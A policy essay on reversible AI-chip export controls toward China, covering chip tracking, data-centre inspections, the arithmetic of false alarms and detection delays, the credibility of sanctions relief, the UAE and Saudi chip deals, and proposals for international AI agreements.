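Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location doesn't show which. To find out, the seller has to identify the customer, and often the customer's customers. Avellar suggests software that searches company filings for hidden owners. The software works before a sale but doesn't reveal who logs in afterwards.

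Cloud providers know more than sellers do about how much computing each customer uses, because they meter it for billing. An agreement could require them to give an auditor the totals. But Tang and Tran report that if a developer could split a job across about ten clusters, monitors might need to set their threshold ten times lower, which would bring many more ordinary customers under scrutiny.

Inspectors can use electricity meters to roughly check how many chips a site is running. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts. A site that declared 50,000 chips but drew 140 megawatts would need to explain the difference. But 8,000 chips need only about 11 megawatts, which could be hard to notice in a large industrial area. Network monitoring could help distinguish training from running finished models, because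 chips training one large model exchange data constantly. Inspectors might also limit the traffic between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but the groups couldn't train a model together.

Confirming what a training run did would require much more. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Chips record a fingerprint of the model's weights from time to time.
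2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model.
3. Inspectors choose a short stretch at random, repeat it on computers they trust and check that the result matches the fingerprint.

A developer who secretly trained another model would have fingerprints that matched no declared run. Researchers have tested parts of this method on small models, but no government uses it. At full scale, inspectors would have to allow for tiny rounding differences between runs and find a way to repeat the work without seeing the developer's secrets.

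### Supercomputers under guard

Sellers have supervised exported computers before. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP/14 supercomputer for weather forecasting, after refusing to sell the faster model India wanted. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the computer could also be used to simulate nuclear explosions. India accepted limits on who could use the computer and for what, and American staff stayed at the site in New Delhi to supervise it. Safeguards of this kind usually included logs of the jobs a machine ran.

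The forecasting centre used Cray machines through much of the 1990s, although public accounts don't make clear how long the close supervision lasted. No misuse of the original machine is known, so the safeguards apparently worked, but they did not stop India from getting computing power elsewhere. India started its own supercomputer programme in 1988. By 1991 it had a machine made of many linked ordinary processors, which no American supervised, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons again.

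Resident staff would suit today's largest data centres quite well, since one site can hold 100,000 chips, but they would be far too expensive for hundreds of small sites. BIS also has too few people. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar thinks even that would not be enough and suggests accrediting private auditors, a system that doesn't exist yet.

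American officials already make some visits inside China, under a 1998 understanding between the two governments that was revised in 2004. China's commerce ministry arranges them, so surprise visits are impossible. After the visits stalled during the pandemic, BIS announced a new policy in October 2022. If a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on a warning list, and after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. China allowed visits to resume, and that December BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the warning list. A deadline with a known penalty seems to have worked there, though the penalty applied only to individual companies.

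### When an alarm is wrong

Even a good check will accuse honest sites. Suppose that a fraction *r* of sites cheat in a given quarter, the check catches a fraction *c* of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

*rc* / (*rc* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Take a check that catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest sites, and apply it to 1,000 sites.

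| Sites that cheat | Cheats caught | Honest sites flagged | Alarms that are right | Right after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 47.5 | 19 | 71% | 98% |
| 10 (1%) | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% | 90% |

When cheating is rare, most alarms are false because compliant sites far outnumber those that cheat. If a regime deterred cheating well, a larger share of its alarms would therefore be false.

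This is a serious problem for automatic restoration. If a country had 100 sites, all honest, and any alarm brought the whole control back, the chance of a wrongful restoration in a single quarter would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a second check, which confirms 90% of real cheats and wrongly confirms 5% of honest sites. The second check makes alarms far more reliable, but the two checks together miss about 15% of cheats, compared with 5% for the first check alone. The second check has to use different evidence, because studying the same signal again would repeat its errors. If a location signal raised the alarm, for example, an inspector should visit and switch on the chips.

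Even with two checks, a country with 100 honest sites would face a wrongful finding in about one out of every ten quarters. A finding at one site should therefore normally stop deliveries only to that site. The national control could return if inspectors confirmed cheating at several sites, or a single serious breach of the kind described earlier.

The sender could freeze the next shipment to the site for, say, three weeks after the first alarm, without waiting for the second check. This would stop a cheating buyer from getting more chips during that time, and would delay an honest buyer only a little.

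### How much a cheat can do before anyone notices

If inspectors visit every *T* days and catch cheating with probability *c* each time, a cheat who starts on a random day lasts on average

*T*(1/*c* − 1/2)

If inspectors visit every 90 days (*T*) and each visit has a 95% chance (*c*) of detecting a violation, a violation that starts at a random time goes undetected for about 50 days on average. One that starts the day after a visit goes undetected for an average of *T*/*c*, or about 95 days. If dummy servers cut the chance of detection to 50%, that average rises to 180 days.

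If the roughly 8,000 chips in the alleged front-company order all matched the H100 and ran at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 2.8 × 10²³ operations a day.

| How the cheating comes to light | Days | Operations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stop answering and inspectors visit | 20 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | More than one DeepSeek V3 |
| Quarterly inspections, starting just after one | 95 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | A little over one GPT-4 |
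| A criminal inquiry | 730 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | Ten GPT-4s, or two-fifths of Grok 4 |

The last row is close to what happened with Megaspeed, where at least 23 months passed between the start of the Commerce inquiry and the first charges that described the company's role. The timetable of a criminal investigation is a poor guide for a diplomatic agreement, because investigators need proof that will stand up in court, while the parties to an agreement could act on weaker evidence.

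Even slow detection may be enough to protect a lead, since 8,000 diverted chips would need about 50 years to complete a training run on the scale of the largest in late 2026. It may not be enough if the sender fears a particular capability that is already within reach, or if more chips are diverted. A company that diverted 136,000 such chips could match Grok 4's training in about 106 days, so quarterly visits might detect the diversion only as the training finished.

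Nuclear inspectors set their schedules by how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could make it into weapon parts in weeks. It allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first. Inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear material, and can find traces of forbidden enrichment by wiping equipment with a cloth, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has ranked videos. However, a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so an agency could count and register them before they spread.

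### Intrusiveness, trade secrets and spying

Transformer reports that critics of the Chip Security Act argue compulsory tracking would drive foreign customers from American chips to Huawei, and that Nvidia is concerned about losing customers' trust. Burga replies that a delay check reveals only a broad area and nothing about the customer's data. Huawei also can't export enough chips to replace Nvidia for now. Letting reluctant customers opt out would defeat the purpose of tracking, because smugglers would opt out first.

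Inspections put trade secrets at greater risk than location checks do. A visitor can see how a company arranges and cools its machines, and a training record contains the data and methods that competitors most want. Inspectors could rerun the training on a sealed computer at the developer's site that would report only whether the result matched. But both governments would have to trust that computer, and nobody has built one that a suspicious state has agreed to accept. In the meantime, inspectors could limit themselves to counting chips and reading meters, and the developer could cover whatever they didn't need to see.

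Beijing would have good reason to worry that inspectors would spy. In 1999 the press reported, and American officials partly confirmed, that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to help it eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Inspectors at a data centre could look for weak points in its network, or note which building to bomb. Commercial satellites already show where the big data centres are, so inspections would add less to the risk of bombing than they might seem to. The risk to the network is harder to reduce. Using inspectors from neutral countries would help, as would using inspection equipment that both governments had taken apart beforehand. China would probably also ask to inspect American data centres, and Washington would then have the same worries about its own laboratories.

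It would be easier to start by checking chips that Chinese customers rent in third countries. A Malaysian operator can show an auditor its power bills, chip identities and customer accounts without any American having to enter China. The Chinese customer would lose some privacy, but it already runs its work on another company's machines.

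## Whether governments and firms believe the promises

A Chinese company that opens its accounts at a Malaysian data centre to auditors can't be sure that a clean audit will keep its chips running. The US government might restore a control because of a scandal, an election or a tariff dispute, even if China has kept every promise. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a government would gain from making a promise, but everyone can see that it may not want to keep it later.

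The target of reversible chip controls doubts that relief will last. It may also doubt that the United States would cut off supply after a breach, because by then American companies would be profiting from the sales and the US government would be collecting tariffs on them. At the $30,000 a chip assumed earlier, 850,000 H200s would bring Nvidia $25.5 billion, and the 25% tariff would bring the Treasury up to $6.4 billion.

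### When relying on imports pays

Suppose that buying American chips saves the target an amount *s* each year compared with making its own. If the sender cuts off supply, the target loses *L*, because it has neglected its own factories and written its software for the wrong chips. If the chance of a cut-off in a given year is *p*, relying on imports pays only when

*p* × *L* < *s*, or *p* < *s* / *L*

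With a saving of 10 and a loss of 40, the chance has to be below 10 / 40 = 25%.

A country can also import and pay for a backup. Suppose supporting domestic chipmakers costs 4 a year and reduces the loss from 40 to 10. Relying on imports alone is worth 10 − 40*p*, and importing with a backup is worth 6 − 10*p*. The backup is worth having once *p* exceeds about 13%, and the country should stop importing only if *p* exceeds 60%.

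Chinese buyers have little reason to assume a low *p*. In October 2022, October 2023, April 2025 and November 2026, or about once a year, Washington restricted computing power that they had been obtaining legally. Each loss was smaller than in the example, since buyers kept the chips they already had and Washington reopened H20 sales after three months. Even so, a planner in Beijing would probably want a backup.

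### Why an easy switch weakens its own relief

In *Removing the Barriers* (2014), a brief on the Iran negotiations, Rosenberg recommended that Washington at first waive its sanctions but leave the laws in place, so that it could quickly reapply the sanctions. She acknowledged that this might make Iran and private companies doubt that relief would last. Clingendael's *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025) lists this trade-off between reversibility and credibility among the main dilemmas of sanctions relief.

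The target's doubts also weaken the sender's threat. What deters a breach is the *extra* chance of a cut-off that the breach brings, multiplied by the loss:

(chance after a breach − chance without one) × *L*

Suppose a cutoff would cause the target a loss of 40. If the sender cuts off supply 90% of the time after a breach and 10% of the time otherwise, a breach raises the target's expected loss by 0.8 × 40 = 32. If trade disputes lead the sender to cut off supply 40% of the time even without a breach, that increase falls to 20, and a target that could gain 25 by cheating now has reason to do it. If lobbying by exporters instead reduces cutoffs after a breach to 50%, the increase falls to 16. A target that has paid for a backup loses only 10 in a cutoff, so even at the original 90% and 10% rates, a breach raises its expected loss by only 8.

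How quickly a sender can restore controls therefore matters less than what triggers it to do so. An honest target has little to fear from a sender that can act within a day but does so only after a breach. False alarms weaken that assurance. For a country with 100 honest sites, the two-stage inspections described earlier would produce a wrongful finding in about one of every ten quarters, which means a 34% chance of at least one a year (1 − 0.9⁴). If any finding restored the whole control, inspection errors alone would make full reliance too risky.

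### What research on ending sanctions can tell

Researchers have studied how sanctions end far more than how export controls end. Sanctions usually aim to change a government's behaviour, while a chip control also works by keeping chips away from a country even if its government's behaviour never changes.

The main dataset comes from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), whose researchers coded official documents on sanctions by the United States, the European Union, the UN and regional organisations. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) covers 399 cases, and senders had lifted the sanctions in more than 73% of them by 2018. Sanctions ended sooner if the sender had stated clearly what would end them. They lasted longer if the sender changed its goals, as Washington did with the H20, or invested in monitoring. Senders may invest most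 in monitoring when they already expect a long dispute, so this last result doesn't necessarily count against inspections.

The United States seldom plans for how its sanctions will end. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel 2019), which used an earlier version of the data, found expiry dates in only 5% of American sanctions decisions and review provisions in about 10%. More than a third of the American documents set no clear objective. An expiry date on a sanction makes relief the default, but under the Affiliates Rule it is the relief that expires, so restriction is the default.

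Fewer than half of sanctions end with at least some compliance, according to GIGA's researchers, and fewer than a third end with complete compliance, according to GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*. Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, used a competing-risks model to estimate separately what makes targets comply and what makes senders give up. Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics unstable. Senders were more likely to give up after a change of leader, or when the two governments were politically aligned.

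That last result is the closest this research comes to showing the effect of a diplomatic thaw, and it suggests that friendlier relations can bring relief without concessions. A target that knows this may decide to wait for the next president. China's economy and politics also don't much resemble those of the targets that complied.

None of these figures measures how often relief is later reversed, which is what a target most needs to know. Grauvogel and Attia (2020), in *How Do International Sanctions End?*, criticise earlier studies for treating the end of sanctions as a single event. They note that the EU lifted sanctions on Fiji and Togo and later reimposed them on the same grounds, and that President Trump tightened restrictions on Cuba that President Obama had eased.

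Dorussen and Mo (2001), in *Ending Economic Sanctions*, modelled sanctions as bargaining in which a government can make it harder for itself to back down by involving domestic groups that care about the dispute. A leader who does back down then faces *audience costs*, meaning political damage at home. Using sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990, they found that such commitments affected how long sanctions lasted. The commitments strengthen a government's bargaining position but make the dispute harder to settle. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales would commit Washington in much the same way.

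Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argued that governments consider future disputes as well as the current one. A government that expects frequent conflict is more willing to impose sanctions, but its target concedes less because a concession now could weaken it in the next dispute. His statistical tests supported the model. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, added case studies of Russia's dealings with its neighbours and of American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation in Korea. Governments often sanctioned adversaries but rarely won much from them. They were reluctant to sanction allies, though they sometimes won large concessions when they did. If the pattern holds for chip controls, the United States has a better chance of winning concessions from the Netherlands than from China.

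In *The Hard Part* (2018), Richard Nephew, who was the lead sanctions expert on the American team negotiating with Iran, argues that sanctions have power because the sender can end the pain as well as inflict it. A target that expects the pain to continue whatever it does has no reason to comply. This applies more to chip controls that Washington uses for bargaining than to those meant only to deny China chips, which can succeed even if Beijing expects them to be permanent.

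### China's purchases and its own chips

Nvidia told investors that it sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter when the April 2025 ban began. In the quarter that ended in October, after Washington had reopened sales, Nvidia sold about $50 million of them. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million of the chips, so most of the reluctance to buy came from their government.

The reliance calculation can explain why companies and government disagreed. A company that loses access to American chips can rent some abroad or use its stockpile, so its loss might be 15 against a saving of 10. It would buy if *p*, the chance of a cut-off, was below 67%. Beijing has to count the damage to the whole chip industry, and with a loss of 40 it would favor buying only if *p* was below 25%. If both expected a 40% chance of a cut-off, the company would order chips and the government would try to block the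 order. This difference may also explain why internet companies ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat in Hong Kong.

Beijing has also made domestic chips more attractive. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. The Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Huawei's output is nearly doubling in 2026.

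Lutnick hurt the American case in July 2025 when he said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". A buyer who hears this learns that the seller is trying to raise *L*. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets the H200 policy similarly, arguing that a complete cut-off could speed up foreign competitors' own chipmaking, while limits on volume and performance could keep them following the United States for a long time at less cost.

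All this is consistent with Beijing expecting relief to be temporary, but doesn't prove that it does. China set targets for making its own chips in 2015, long before the AI controls. Wu, in *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, written for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that the H20's return could ease a shortage but not change China's long-term course. A desire to protect Huawei's sales would also explain most of what Beijing did. Washington has never offered chips on terms that would be hard to reverse, so nobody knows whether Beijing would have accepted such an offer.

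Wu also explains that substitution is slow because more than four million developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, while Huawei's equivalent is much less widely used. This gap raises both the yearly saving from staying with Nvidia and the loss from a sudden cut-off. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much notice a company gets.

### Minerals as counter-leverage

Beijing can make an American promise more believable by ensuring that breaking it would hurt the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. If Washington expects to lose these supplies after a cut-off, it is less likely to order one, and *p* falls. The rare-earth restrictions of 2025 had this effect when they helped bring back the H20. Wu concludes that China can win exceptions to the controls when it has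 strong leverage.

However, the threat of retaliation discourages justified cut-offs as well as arbitrary ones. If China broke a promise about military use and was cut off for it, it could restrict gallium exports just as easily.

China's leverage over rare earths also weakens with use, because American buyers must likewise decide how far to rely on a foreign supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Washington was paying for a backup supplier, much as Beijing does with Huawei. New mines and refineries take years to build, so the threat to withhold minerals should remain strong for some time, but each embargo makes the next backup easier to justify.

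This may be one reason Beijing held back after the November 2026 remote-access rule and kept its minerals ban suspended. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was separating the chip dispute from the truce, and that it "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further.

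Beijing's patience is weak evidence that it trusts American promises, because it has other reasons to wait. Xi wants calm before a party leadership congress in 2027, and the effect of the new rule depends on how strictly Washington enforces it. The US trade representative also expects to finish an investigation of Chinese overcapacity by the end of the year that could lead to new tariffs. If Beijing expects further American action, it has good reason to save its strongest threat.

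### Does Beijing believe the American threat?

In 2025 a committee of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off for fear of angering Beijing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relays this from a June 2026 Reuters report. A State Department official had already told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. If so, good relations protected the company from controls that exist to punish such conduct.

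Five months later Washington restricted rented computing after an election defeat and the Megaspeed scandal. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of chip sales to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for the Chinese.

Beijing could reasonably conclude from these events that Washington's threats are real but depend little on what China does. In that case, a breach would not make a cut-off much more likely, and China would have little reason to rely on American chips or to behave well to keep them. The Megaspeed case is a partial exception, because the suspected evasion did come from companies serving Chinese customers.

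### Companies under reversible rules

Governments can't make companies return after lifting a restriction. *Six Months Later* (Nephew, 2016) records that in the six months after sanctions on Iran eased in January 2016, Western governments did everything the nuclear deal required on paper. Most large banks still stayed away. They feared the remaining American sanctions and the possible return of the old ones, and they often couldn't tell who controlled an Iranian company.

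Iran had other problems besides the fear of a reversal. Oil fell from an average of about $111 a barrel in 2012 to near $42 in 2016. Nephew calculated that even if Iran exported a third more oil than in 2012, it would earn about half as much. Iran's own rules also put off investors, and it had not yet settled the new contract it planned to offer foreign oil companies. Nephew found more progress in cars and aircraft.

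An earlier episode shows how cautious banks can be even when a trade is legal. American sanctions had always allowed sales of food and medicine to Iran, and under the interim nuclear agreement of 2014 the six powers set up a special payment channel for them. Rosenberg found that in six months no transactions appeared to have gone through it. That June, American regulators had fined the French bank BNP about $9 billion for violating sanctions. A bank that hoped to earn $50 million a year from Iranian business would need the yearly chance of such a fine to be below

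50 million / 9 billion ≈ 0.6%

Companies that waited were soon proved right. Trump won the presidency less than 11 months after sanctions relief for Iran began, and 38 North's *How to Structure Sanctions Relief in Any Future DPRK Deal* (2018) argues that foreign businesses never became confident that the Iran deal would last.

The pattern returned in 2026, after the United States signed a memorandum with Iran on 17 June. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the memorandum promised to end all American sanctions and to seek the end of the UN resolutions, on a timetable to be settled in a final deal. Dlouhy and Mason (2026) described banks and companies struggling with a "shifting patchwork" of permissions and restrictions. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, warned that businesses might stay out because of past reversals. In Dawn's *Why undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't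 be easy*, the risk adviser Brett Erickson expected no multi-billion-dollar commitments until Iran's situation was more stable. Three months after the signing, the United States tried to renew the UN panel on Iran sanctions. This was not necessarily a breach, because the memorandum had set no timetable, but it would have alarmed anyone who had already invested.

Chip companies have been less cautious, because a chip seller's business is finished once the customer has paid, while an oilfield may take decades to repay an investor. The seller's main risk is the stock it has already made or ordered, which is why Nvidia took its $4.5 billion charge for the H20 and AMD took one of about $800 million for a similar chip. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Nvidia was asking Chinese buyers to pay for H200s in full in advance, without the right to cancel. These terms pass the risk of an American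 reversal to the buyers, which makes relief worth even less to them.

Companies also try to change *p* directly. Shortly before the H20's return, Huang reportedly told Trump that China could bring billions of dollars in sales, according to CEPA. Successful lobbying makes relief last longer, but it also protects sales to a buyer that has broken its promises. Customers outside China have begun to notice the reversals too. Wu expects European companies that depend on Nvidia's technology, such as SAP and Bosch, to look for other suppliers if American policy keeps changing.

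### What could make the promises more believable

Each remedy below changes the target's calculation. The figures use the earlier saving of 10 and loss of 40, and the effect sizes are invented.

| Remedy | Effect on the calculation | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice | Loss falls to 30, so reliance pays up to a 33% chance of a cut-off | Up to 90 days |
| Compensation for half the loss | Loss falls to 20, so reliance pays up to 50% | None |
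| A law protecting the relief | Chance of a cut-off falls | Months or years, unless the law allows exceptions |
| Matched obligations | Chance of a cut-off falls, because the sender loses something too | None |

*Notice* helps most with rented chips and orders still in production. The drawback for the sender is that renters can finish computing work before the deadline. The sender would also need to freeze deliveries on the first day, as in the wind-down proposed earlier.

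*Compensation* doesn't delay anything, but Congress would be very unlikely to vote to pay Tencent. Refunding a buyer's advance payments from a neutral bank would be easier to defend, because the money would still belong to the buyer. The government could also compensate American exporters, which would give them less reason to fight a justified cut-off. Tariffs on a full H200 allowance would raise $6.4 billion, more than enough to cover a charge as large as the one Nvidia took on the H20. Exporters would have to bear part of any loss; otherwise they would build up stock at public expense.

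Legislation protects restrictions better than it protects relief. A CEPA article on Moscow's demand for permanent sanctions relief points out that Congress did not fully lift the 1974 Jackson–Vanik restrictions from Russia until 2012. No law could guarantee permanent relief, because a later Congress could repeal it. Rosenberg noted that even fully terminated sanctions can return quickly, as they did for Libya in 2011. If a law could prevent restrictions from returning, Washington would be unable to respond to a real breach, which would defeat the purpose of a reversible control.

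*Matched obligations* tie each delivery to something the target can also stop, such as access for inspectors. 38 North recommends a similar balance for North Korea, in which each side takes steps that are about equally hard to undo. It also warns that announcing sanctions again is not enough to restore them when they depend on foreign companies and governments. Public opinion makes it harder to agree on who should act first. In survey experiments described in *The Problem of Sanctions Relief*, Chinese respondents were more willing to accept concessions to Washington in return for immediate relief, while American respondents wanted to keep sanctions until China had delivered. Small simultaneous exchanges would partly satisfy both, though after a false alarm both sides might stop at once.

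The most useful addition would be to treat cut-offs differently according to their cause. The sender could always stop supply the same day, but it would owe nothing only if an independent finding had established a serious breach. Otherwise, the target would get its advance payments back plus a penalty, from money the sender had deposited beforehand. An American president could then still act in an emergency, but the United States would pay a penalty for using chips as leverage in a tariff dispute. The finding would have to come from someone other than the sender, which could otherwise avoid the penalty by alleging a breach.

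## Agreements that exchange chip access for commitments

The United States already trades AI chips for commitments, though it has never put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke its own promises. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia get access to American chips, and in return they have promised to guard the chips and invest in the United States. Researchers have proposed broader agreements in which countries would get chips in exchange for testing or limiting the AI they build, but no government has signed one.

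### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, is building it. Under the terms in the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), American companies operate the data centres, and only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power. The two governments also agreed to tighten checks on customers.

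The UAE promised to fund American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The number of chips was less clear. Reuters' sources spoke of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that G42 would keep a fifth of them. The official announcements gave no figure. Six months later Washington approved far fewer. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, puts a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, so the approval covered

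35,000 / 500,000 = 7% of a gigawatt, or 70 megawatts

The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS monitors. Soliman points out that the government has not published them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what would count as a breach, and other countries can't study the terms before asking for a similar deal.

BIS went much further in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removes the licence requirement, with no limit on quantity, for advanced chips going to Emirati government agencies (including the armed forces), G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or BIS's approval. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser on each request for approval and has 30 days to decide.

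The permission for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS issues a further notice. By then the two companies are supposed to have become American or applied again. The permission for government agencies and the American companies has no end date.

BIS gave two reasons for the change, the UAE's own export controls and its help against Iran. Only the first bears directly on the risk of diversion. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Countries often reward allies for help in a war, but that help is little evidence of who will log in to a data centre.

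*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics of the rule fear G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. The November rule on remote access now restricts such rentals above its threshold. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, and G42 is piloting a system that would show American officials who is using its chips in real time. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as tracking every job on the cluster cryptographically. If it works, it would identify the chips' users, which location checks can't do. But G42 built the system, takes part voluntarily and has much to gain from a good result, so BIS would need to test it independently before relying on it.

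The first Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE's ambassador. In early December, G42's data-centre company finished two buildings that will provide the campus's first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is entering commissioning. The embassy had advertised 500 megawatts for 2026.

Because Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country, with some of it underground. This should make the campus harder to bomb, but inspectors would have more sites to visit.

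### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia signed its AI agreements in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, quotes the White House as saying that the memorandum gives the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". During the visit, the kingdom also raised its U.S. investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion, which covers much more than AI.

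Humain, the state-backed Saudi AI company, said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department approved 35,000, about 6% of the planned number, under the same unpublished conditions that applied to G42. Deployment has been slower still. Around September 2026, Humain's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts running, according to Sharikat Mubasher, a Saudi business site. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports a later plan for about 27,000 chips drawing up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1.1 megawatts would run some 350 chips. Humain may have other Nvidia chips elsewhere. It also runs AMD systems, which went live in August according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

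For a reversible control, the small first approval and the expiry date are the parts of the Gulf deals most worth copying. The deals' published terms cover diversion, investment and ties with China, but don't require either Gulf country to test its models or limit its training runs. BIS also approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese companies. Those chips were weaker than GB300s, but it is still odd that Beijing itself promised nothing about AI in return when the Gulf countries accepted conditions.

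### Proposals for a wider bargain

The best-known proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), is modelled on Atoms for Peace, under which President Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in 1953. That programme led to the creation of the IAEA. *Chips for Peace* suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which the United States and its allies would commit to regulating their most advanced AI for safety, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting them. Export controls on chips would serve the third commitment. A member that abandoned its safety rules would presumably lose its access to chips and face the same controls as non-members.

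The proposal is an outline rather than a treaty text, and the nuclear arrangement it is modeled on had a serious failure. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using American heavy water. Canada and the United States had intended the reactor and heavy water for peaceful use, and neither country could take back the plutonium.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) had proposed a more detailed mechanism a year earlier. A new international organisation would audit countries, not companies, and certify those whose AI regulation met its standards. Certified countries could refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified ones, and refuse to buy products that relied on their AI. The organisation would withdraw access by cancelling a country's certificate. Leaving that decision to the organisation rather than the sender would reassure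 the target. But the United States would have to accept audits of its own regulation, and might be overruled on whether China's met the standards.

The most restrictive draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and would move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. A hidden cluster at that limit, running at 40% of full speed, would need about five years to reach the banned total:

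10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 1,800 days

Members would not supply chips to countries outside the agreement. The draft would allow sabotage and even military action against a state that persisted in dangerous development. Few governments would agree to that today, and the training limit would ban models that companies already sell. But unlike American chip controls, the draft treats both countries alike.

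All these agreements require that inspectors can see what large clusters are doing. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods. Some use the chips or devices attached to them, while others rely on people, through interviews and whistleblower protections. A country that learned to defeat the hardware checks would still have to stop its engineers from reporting violations. Much of the equipment needed for these methods does not exist yet.

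Two Chinese proposals treat chip access as something countries should have anyway, so neither offers inspections or limits on Chinese training in exchange for it. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and complained of the shortage of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. That would have let Huawei make more AI chips, and China would have made trade concessions in return.

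### Offer nothing, or stop restricting

Some people think the United States should not offer a rival any chips, whatever it promises. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracies should sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. Chips are the main bottleneck, in his view, and withholding them buys time to make AI safe. In September, when he announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On this argument, a lead is what allows a careful developer to slow down. (Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers.)

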